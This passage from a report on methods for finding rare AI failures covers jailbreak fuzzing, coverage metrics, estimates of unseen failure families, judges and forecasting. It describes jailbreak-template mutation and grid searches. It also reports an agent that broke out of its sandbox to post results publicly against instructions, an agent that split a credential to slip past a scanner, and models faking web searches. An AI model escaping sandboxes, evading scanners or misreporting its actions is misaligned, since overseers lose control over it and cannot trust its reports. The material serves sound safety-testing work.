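The similarity search ranks A first because it is close to the failure, and TensorFuzz discards A for the same reason. TensorFuzz keeps C because it is the least familiar prompt, while the similarity search ranks it last.

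A similarity search uses distance to choose which prompts to test, whereas TensorFuzz tests all four and uses distance to choose which ones to alter next. If A fails, TensorFuzz still reports it but doesn't search for more prompts like it. Active search is designed to balance searching near known failures with exploring new areas, while TensorFuzz keeps inputs based only on their novelty.

### What TensorFuzz found

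Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on small networks. They trained a digit classifier using a formula they had deliberately written carelessly, so that it could produce invalid numbers, though none of the standard images triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random changes failed to trigger it in ten runs of 100,000 inputs each. A gradient-based search would be hard to apply because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to an invalid one.

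TensorFuzz then compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers less precisely. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found altered versions on which they disagreed for about 70% of the images it started from. Changing the images at random produced no new disagreements.

The only test on text tried to make a small language model trained on Shakespeare produce words from a list of ten forbidden ones. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the words, and random search got one. Each method was run only once, so this is weak evidence.

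TensorFuzz keeps pixel values within the normal range and uses only characters from the training text, but this doesn't make its inputs realistic. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, point out that TensorFuzz looks for rare inputs that cause errors such as invalid numbers. Their method uses a model of ordinary data to look for inputs that are likely to occur. A developer who cares mostly about ordinary users would need to restrict the search similarly.

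### Whether coverage predicts failures

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find errors. They added a term that rewards higher coverage to two standard attacks, which alter images until a network gets them wrong. This produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they do not call it useless.

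Some earlier studies had been more favourable to coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that those studies probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because their tests had high coverage.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations for language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that caused an error and one that did not. Both kinds of alteration raised coverage, because both added new texts. Averaged over seven coverage criteria and several older models, including BERT and Llama 2, the error-causing versions added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones.

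One of these criteria counts neurons whose activations on a text fall outside their range in the training data. In models such as Llama 2, it rose by 22.1 points with the errors and 21.6 with the harmless changes. Coverage therefore mostly reflects whether a text is new, not whether it causes a failure. It was better at measuring variety, and rose with the diversity of the test texts in most of the settings Ren and colleagues tried. When they used coverage to guide the creation of new texts, it produced slightly more errors, a gain they report as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

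### Coverage of harmful directions

Most activations have little to do with safety, so a harmless prompt on a new subject can raise neuron coverage as much as a new jailbreak. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to solve this by measuring coverage only along directions related to harmful requests. They recorded a model's activations on 100 harmful prompts and found the 64 directions in which these varied most. A prompt x then has a score for each direction v:

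score = v · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's activation vector and μ is the average activation vector for the 100 harmful prompts. The simplest of the six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold.

Wei and colleagues started with sets of harmful prompts from SorryBench and ORBench and added either harmless prompts or successful jailbreaks. The table shows the average rise in coverage across three models from 2023 and 2024. The first two columns combine five neuron-based criteria, and the last two combine the six new criteria.

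| Added prompts | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Neuron coverage rose more with harmless prompts than with jailbreaks. One of the five criteria, which resembles TensorFuzz's, also rose more with harmless prompts (30% and 39%) than with jailbreaks (15% and 18%). A fuzzer guided by such a measure would probably collect mostly harmless prompts.

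In another test, half the prompts in a pool were harmless or merely reworded. Wei and colleagues ranked the pool by how much each batch added to coverage and took the top half. With the SorryBench prompts, 70% of RACC's selection was useful, compared with 25% for neuron coverage. Random selection would have given about 50%, so neuron coverage did worse than chance.

RACC combines the two rules in the earlier example. Like a similarity search, it starts from known harmful prompts, but it then rewards prompts that differ from those already in the test set. However, its combined score was 25% lower when the test prompts came from categories of harm missing from the initial prompts than when the categories matched. The 64 directions may also partly reflect topic and format, since Wang and colleagues found that these strongly affect how harmful prompts group.

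### Mutating known jailbreaks

Random character changes mostly produce misspelt text, so many fuzzers for language models use another language model to rewrite the prompts. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a gap for a harmful question. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template and has ChatGPT change it, for example by shortening it or merging it with another template. The fuzzer then inserts a question and sends the resulting prompt to the target model. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the fuzzer adds the new template to the pool of templates.

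GPTFuzzer keeps a template if it worked, whether or not it is new, so it searches near known failures. This could lead it to use its whole budget on variants of one template. To prevent this, it favours templates it has rarely used, gives less credit for success after a long chain of changes, and sometimes returns to an earlier template in the chain.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when they started from templates that had failed. The starting templates were already very effective on ChatGPT, where the best one worked unchanged on 99 of 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template worked on only 20 questions and 47 of the 77 templates worked on none, so changing the templates made much more difference.

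*TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) reduced the number of tests, partly by not trying every new template on every question. It needed about 20 queries per jailbreak on GPT-4o, compared with 73 for GPTFuzzer. At 20 queries each, the developer's thousand tests would produce about 50 jailbreaks, more than the 40 triggers in the invented example. But all 50 could be variants of a few templates, and a newer model might require many more tests per jailbreak.

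### Filling a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made variety part of the search. Their method fills a grid with ten kinds of risk, such as self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt from a random cell and choose a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts.
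2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Run the target model and have a judge compare its answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. Keep the prompt that led to the more harmful answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. That is about 22 rounds per working prompt for the Llama models. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

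Without the third step, 99% of the prompts worked on Llama 2, but many were near copies of one another. A measure of shared wording, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have chosen this version, even though its prompts were less varied.

The results also depend on the judge. In a separate test with 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours, one automated judge counted 66 successful jailbreaks and another counted 8.

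Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. On 300 prompts from other runs of the search, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. A developer should therefore repeat the search after a repair, not just retest prompts from earlier searches.

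Rainbow Teaming can generate its own starting prompts, so it depends less on known jailbreaks than GPTFuzzer does. It depends instead on the researchers' lists of risks and styles, because the grid has no cell for anything they left out. *RainbowPlus* (2025) builds on the same grid search. SURF uses a longer list of attributes but has a similar limitation.

### Failures near other failures

GPTFuzzer is based on the assumption that changing a successful attack is a good way to find another. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) tests a similar idea on world models, which predict what will happen after an action and can help a robot plan. In the main task, an agent pushes a block towards a goal. An input is a set of starting conditions, such as the positions of the agent and the block, and a failure is a large prediction error.

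The search method BasinLens considers only starting conditions that the simulator accepts. It favours conditions close to the worst failures so far, but also those far from everything it has tested, and combines both criteria with a statistical estimate of the risk. With 64 tests and 12,016 possible inputs, BasinLens found a severe failure in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. A standard method that used only the statistical estimate found one in 40.6% of runs, and the gap between it and BasinLens could be due to chance. In four studies of models that predict Atari games, random search or a standard method did best.

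Shi and colleagues also checked whether failures lie close together. They took the eight worst-scoring inputs from a different set of 3,510 and retested the inputs around them with new random seeds. Each neighbour differed from the original by one step in one value. The average risk was 1.252 around the worst failures, 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. These averages include the original inputs, so 1.252 may slightly overstate the risk of the worst failures' neighbours.

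This is good evidence for searching near known failures in that task. But Shi and colleagues measured nearness between inputs, not between the model's activations, so the result doesn't test latent similarity. Moving a block by one step also has more predictable effects than editing a prompt, where one different word could change whether Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a correct sum.

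## Failures that resemble none on record

A similarity search can find only failures that have something in common with the seeds. The developer cannot tell from the list of confirmed triggers how many failures are unlike the seeds.

### How a search misses failures

The most obvious gap is a failure from a family with no seed. If all five of the developer's seeds are requests for dangerous instructions, they would not lead the search to calculator hacking, in which GPT-5 models pretended to run web searches, because it is unrelated to such requests. Nobody appears to have hidden one family of failures in a corpus and measured how often seeds from other families help find it.

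The corpus may also contain no instance of the failure, either because the failure is too rare or because it arises only in situations that the older models in the log never reached. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a weakness, so logs of their runs would end before the failure begins.

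Seeds from user reports leave out failures that users don't notice or don't mind. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives examples from ChatGPT. One user wanted to make a girl cry, and the assistant helped with increasingly harsh tactics. Another wanted better wording for a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant wrote it, although it had earlier advised against asking for money. People who get what they asked for have little reason to complain, so a search seeded with complaints would mostly find failures that annoy the user.

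Failures that look the same to a user can have different internal causes. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake and repeated its answer when the user objected. A model can also be confidently wrong because it treats an unfamiliar name as familiar, as Gemma did when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened its feature for known names. If all the seeds contain unfamiliar names, a query built from their activations may represent that cause and miss the earthquake question.

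Some failures build up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue, instead of taking the next step. OpenAI reports that its agent tried to get a login credential past a security scanner by splitting it into two pieces and joining them later. A vector for each step would not capture the pattern, and a single vector for the whole run would average the few important steps with hundreds of others. The developer could compute vectors for groups of neighbouring steps, but would have to guess how many steps the next failure will take.

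A model update changes both the vectors and the failures, so old seeds may stop failing while new failures appear far from any of them. Failures can also shift without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between consecutive releases, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A new system prompt also changes the activations for every user message that follows it, so the developer should compute the vectors with the current prompt.

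Attackers can also build inputs that look ordinary in the model's activations, and a search by activations would rank these low.

### Estimating what is missing

The developer can estimate how much is missing from a random sample of failures. Suppose the developer tests random prompts until 200 have failed and sorts the failures into families. Twelve of the families have only one member. The chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen family is then about

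families with one member / failures = 12/200 = 6%

Of the 200 failures in the random sample, 12 are each the only one from their family. The order of the sample is arbitrary, so any of the 200 could have come last, and in 12 of those cases the last failure would have revealed a new family.

The mathematician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. If a family makes up a share p of all failures, it appears exactly once among n failures with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). The estimate therefore averages Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), summed over all families. The true chance averages Σ p(1 − p)^n, and the two averages differ by at most 1/n.

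A single sample can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the chance of a new family is only guaranteed to be below 42%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points would take about 10,300 failures. But the formula allows for the worst possible mix of families, and the usual error is much smaller. Chance variation in the count of 12 would typically move the estimate by about two percentage points.

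The 6% is a share of failures, not of prompts. If 1% of prompts fail, about 0.06% of prompts, or 600 in a million, would reveal a new family. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen failures are.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied the idea to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A judge described the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 families. They drew sessions at random from this collection, so they could calculate the true chance that the next session would show an unseen family. That chance fell slowly as they drew more sessions, from about 15% to below 10%.

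Developers who recalculate the estimate after every test and stop at the first low value will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. To account for this, Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds at every point in the testing with a chosen confidence, here 95%. The limit took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%. Using an automated judge for most of the labels reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

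The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the failures. The 538 families came from at most 1,033 failed sessions, an average of fewer than two per family. Broader families would have given a lower estimate. If every failure counted as its own family, more testing would not lower the estimate unless the failure rate itself fell.

### Why search results give the wrong estimate

This calculation doesn't work on the results of a similarity search. Suppose the 40 triggers in the invented example fall into four families of ten. No family has only one member, so the formula gives a zero chance of a new family. But each family has ten members because the search selected inputs similar to known failures.

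A similar bias arises in fuzzing, because fuzzers that build on earlier inputs do not sample at random. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compared software testing to an ecologist's survey of a forest, with each new program behaviour as a species, and used Good's estimate to predict further discoveries. In early trials on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate despite the bias.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for greybox fuzzers. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer adapts, so earlier results make new discoveries seem less likely than they are. Reaching the level of risk the estimates indicate might take orders of magnitude more testing time. A similarity search may be even more misleading about new families of failures, because it favours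 inputs similar to known failures, while greybox fuzzers favour new behaviour.

The estimate can also be too high when one test reveals several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which 100 runs of a program reach 1,021 pieces of code exactly once each. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Only three of the runs reached any of this code, so the paper uses 3/100, or 3%. A developer whose conversations can each contain several failures should likewise count the conversations that contain a failure seen only once, rather than the failures.

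The developer can correct for a biased selection of prompts if they are chosen at random with known probabilities. Li and colleagues weight each result by P/Q, where P is the prompt's probability in ordinary use and Q is its probability of selection for testing. A prompt that is twice as likely to appear in the tests as in ordinary use therefore gets a weight of one half. But if a search tests only the top thousand prompts, every other prompt has a selection probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. The developer could instead toss a coin before each test to choose between an ordinary random prompt and one that the search ranks highly. Each prompt's selection probability would then be at least half its probability in ordinary use, so no weight would exceed 2.

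Random sampling still requires many tests when failures are rare. In the invented example, where the base rate is 0.01%, finding 200 failures would take about two million random tests, twice the number of prompts in the log.

### When random tests find no failures

If n random tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The chance that all n tests pass, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n.

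A thousand random tests without a failure therefore put the rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 triggers in the developer's million prompts. Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had any new kind of misaligned behaviour in at least 0.003% of its ChatGPT traffic. By this rule, ruling out a particular behaviour at that rate takes 100,000 random tests without a failure, and ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations takes 30 million.

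The rule assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches 80.6% of them, the rate Obeso and colleagues measured for false statements, the bound rises to about 3.7/n. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample, so a thousand passes from the top of a similarity ranking put no limit on the failure rate in the rest of the log.

### Judges that read conversations

A search that doesn't start from known failures needs some other sign that something went wrong. Sheahan used changes in the user's mood. A reasoning model read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this and looked for ones where the user became more upset. It then assessed whether the assistant had done anything to cause the change, and grouped the problems it found. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for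 how its models should behave.

That is a small lift, but the method doesn't need the new failure to resemble an old one. Without instructions about what to look for, it also found differences between models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone compared with GPT-4o's. Users had already complained publicly about this, so the finding is a check that the method works rather than a new discovery.

Stronger judges did better when Sheahan tested three OpenAI models on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to cause failures, labeled by human experts. GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 was better than o1, both at detecting failures without false alarms and at rating their severity. All three models are old, so current judges may find more failures.

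A user's mood is an unreliable sign of failure, because users may be upset for reasons unrelated to the assistant or happy with a false answer they believe. The judge caught the gift-card request only because the messages the user wanted to send expressed distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

Mood also becomes visible only after people have used the model. To look for new failures before release, Williams and colleagues had each new model write the next response in conversations from an older one, then searched the responses with an automated audit. They found in retrospect that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. The method also predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate. The error seems to come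 mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one.

Having a judge read every conversation costs more than ranking vectors. Judging a million conversations would cost about $660 if each cost as much as one answer did for the judge that ranked OLMo's training data. The actual cost would be higher because conversations are longer than single answers, and a stronger judge would add to it.

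The judge has to follow the whole run to catch failures that build up over a long run. After the GitHub incident and others like it, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews each run as it develops and can stop it. In replays of a small number of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. But these tasks came from known failures, so the replays give little evidence about new kinds of failure.

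### Exaggerating what training changed

A developer who has the model from before and after a training stage can exaggerate the difference between them to make rare behaviour common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, does this with logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At every token, it calculates

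amplified = after + α(after − before)

and chooses the next token using the amplified scores. A larger α exaggerates the change more.

Suppose a model can begin its answer with either "No" or "Yes". The score for "No" is 5 before and after training, while the score for "Yes" rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.7% to 1.8%, a change that is easy to miss when reading only a few answers. With α = 3, the score for "Yes" becomes 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, and its probability rises to 27%.

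Goodfire tested this in three experiments:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary answers | Amplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful advice on an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training stage | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted trigger | Producing its hateful phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

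The OLMo result suggests that amplification can give an early warning. By the end of that training stage, the model complied with the request in about 1 in 100 ordinary answers. The harm was mild, though, because the request was for a hurtful remark about a birthday party and many of the answers were merely rude.

Amplification needs no seeds, but the developer has to choose which prompts to run it on. It also takes about twice as much computing per token as running one model, because it needs the scores from both versions. If α is too high, the text stops making sense. The right value ranged from 0.3 in the Llama experiment to 20 in the OLMo one.

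As Goodfire points out, the amplified rates greatly overstate how often the behaviour occurs, so the developer has to measure the real rate separately. The method may also miss a failure that the model had before training, because amplification exaggerates only what training changed. The published experiments used small models and only a few prompts for some behaviours, so it is unclear how well the method works on a leading model.

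### Forecasting rare failures

When testing finds no failures of a particular kind, the developer can still estimate whether some will appear among many more users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of failure for each of 100 to 1,000 queries and extrapolated from the ten highest. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that

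−log Q(n) = c n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the data.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries fail with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in n reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The developer should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to fail about 1.7% of the time, even if none of the original thousand failed in ordinary testing.

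Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024 and earlier. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Even with errors as large as a factor of ten, a forecast can help distinguish a failure that will probably never happen from one that will happen every day.

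Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. Estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, so in a smaller experiment they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries for each substance.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this cost with an approach similar to the propensity bound. They changed the target model's activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model and corrected for the change:

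P(failure) ≈ (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and altered models, and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing at least one failure.

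Rewording a query, even without trying to provoke a failure, could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to others, and a seed's close neighbours may fail far less often than the seed.

Both methods require the developer to say in advance what counts as a failure. They can forecast how often a model will give instructions for making a poison, but they would not have revealed calculator hacking to someone who had never thought of it. Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries and simulated deployment from the same source, so they did not test how well the forecasts remain accurate as attackers adjust their prompts to the model and other users find new uses for it.
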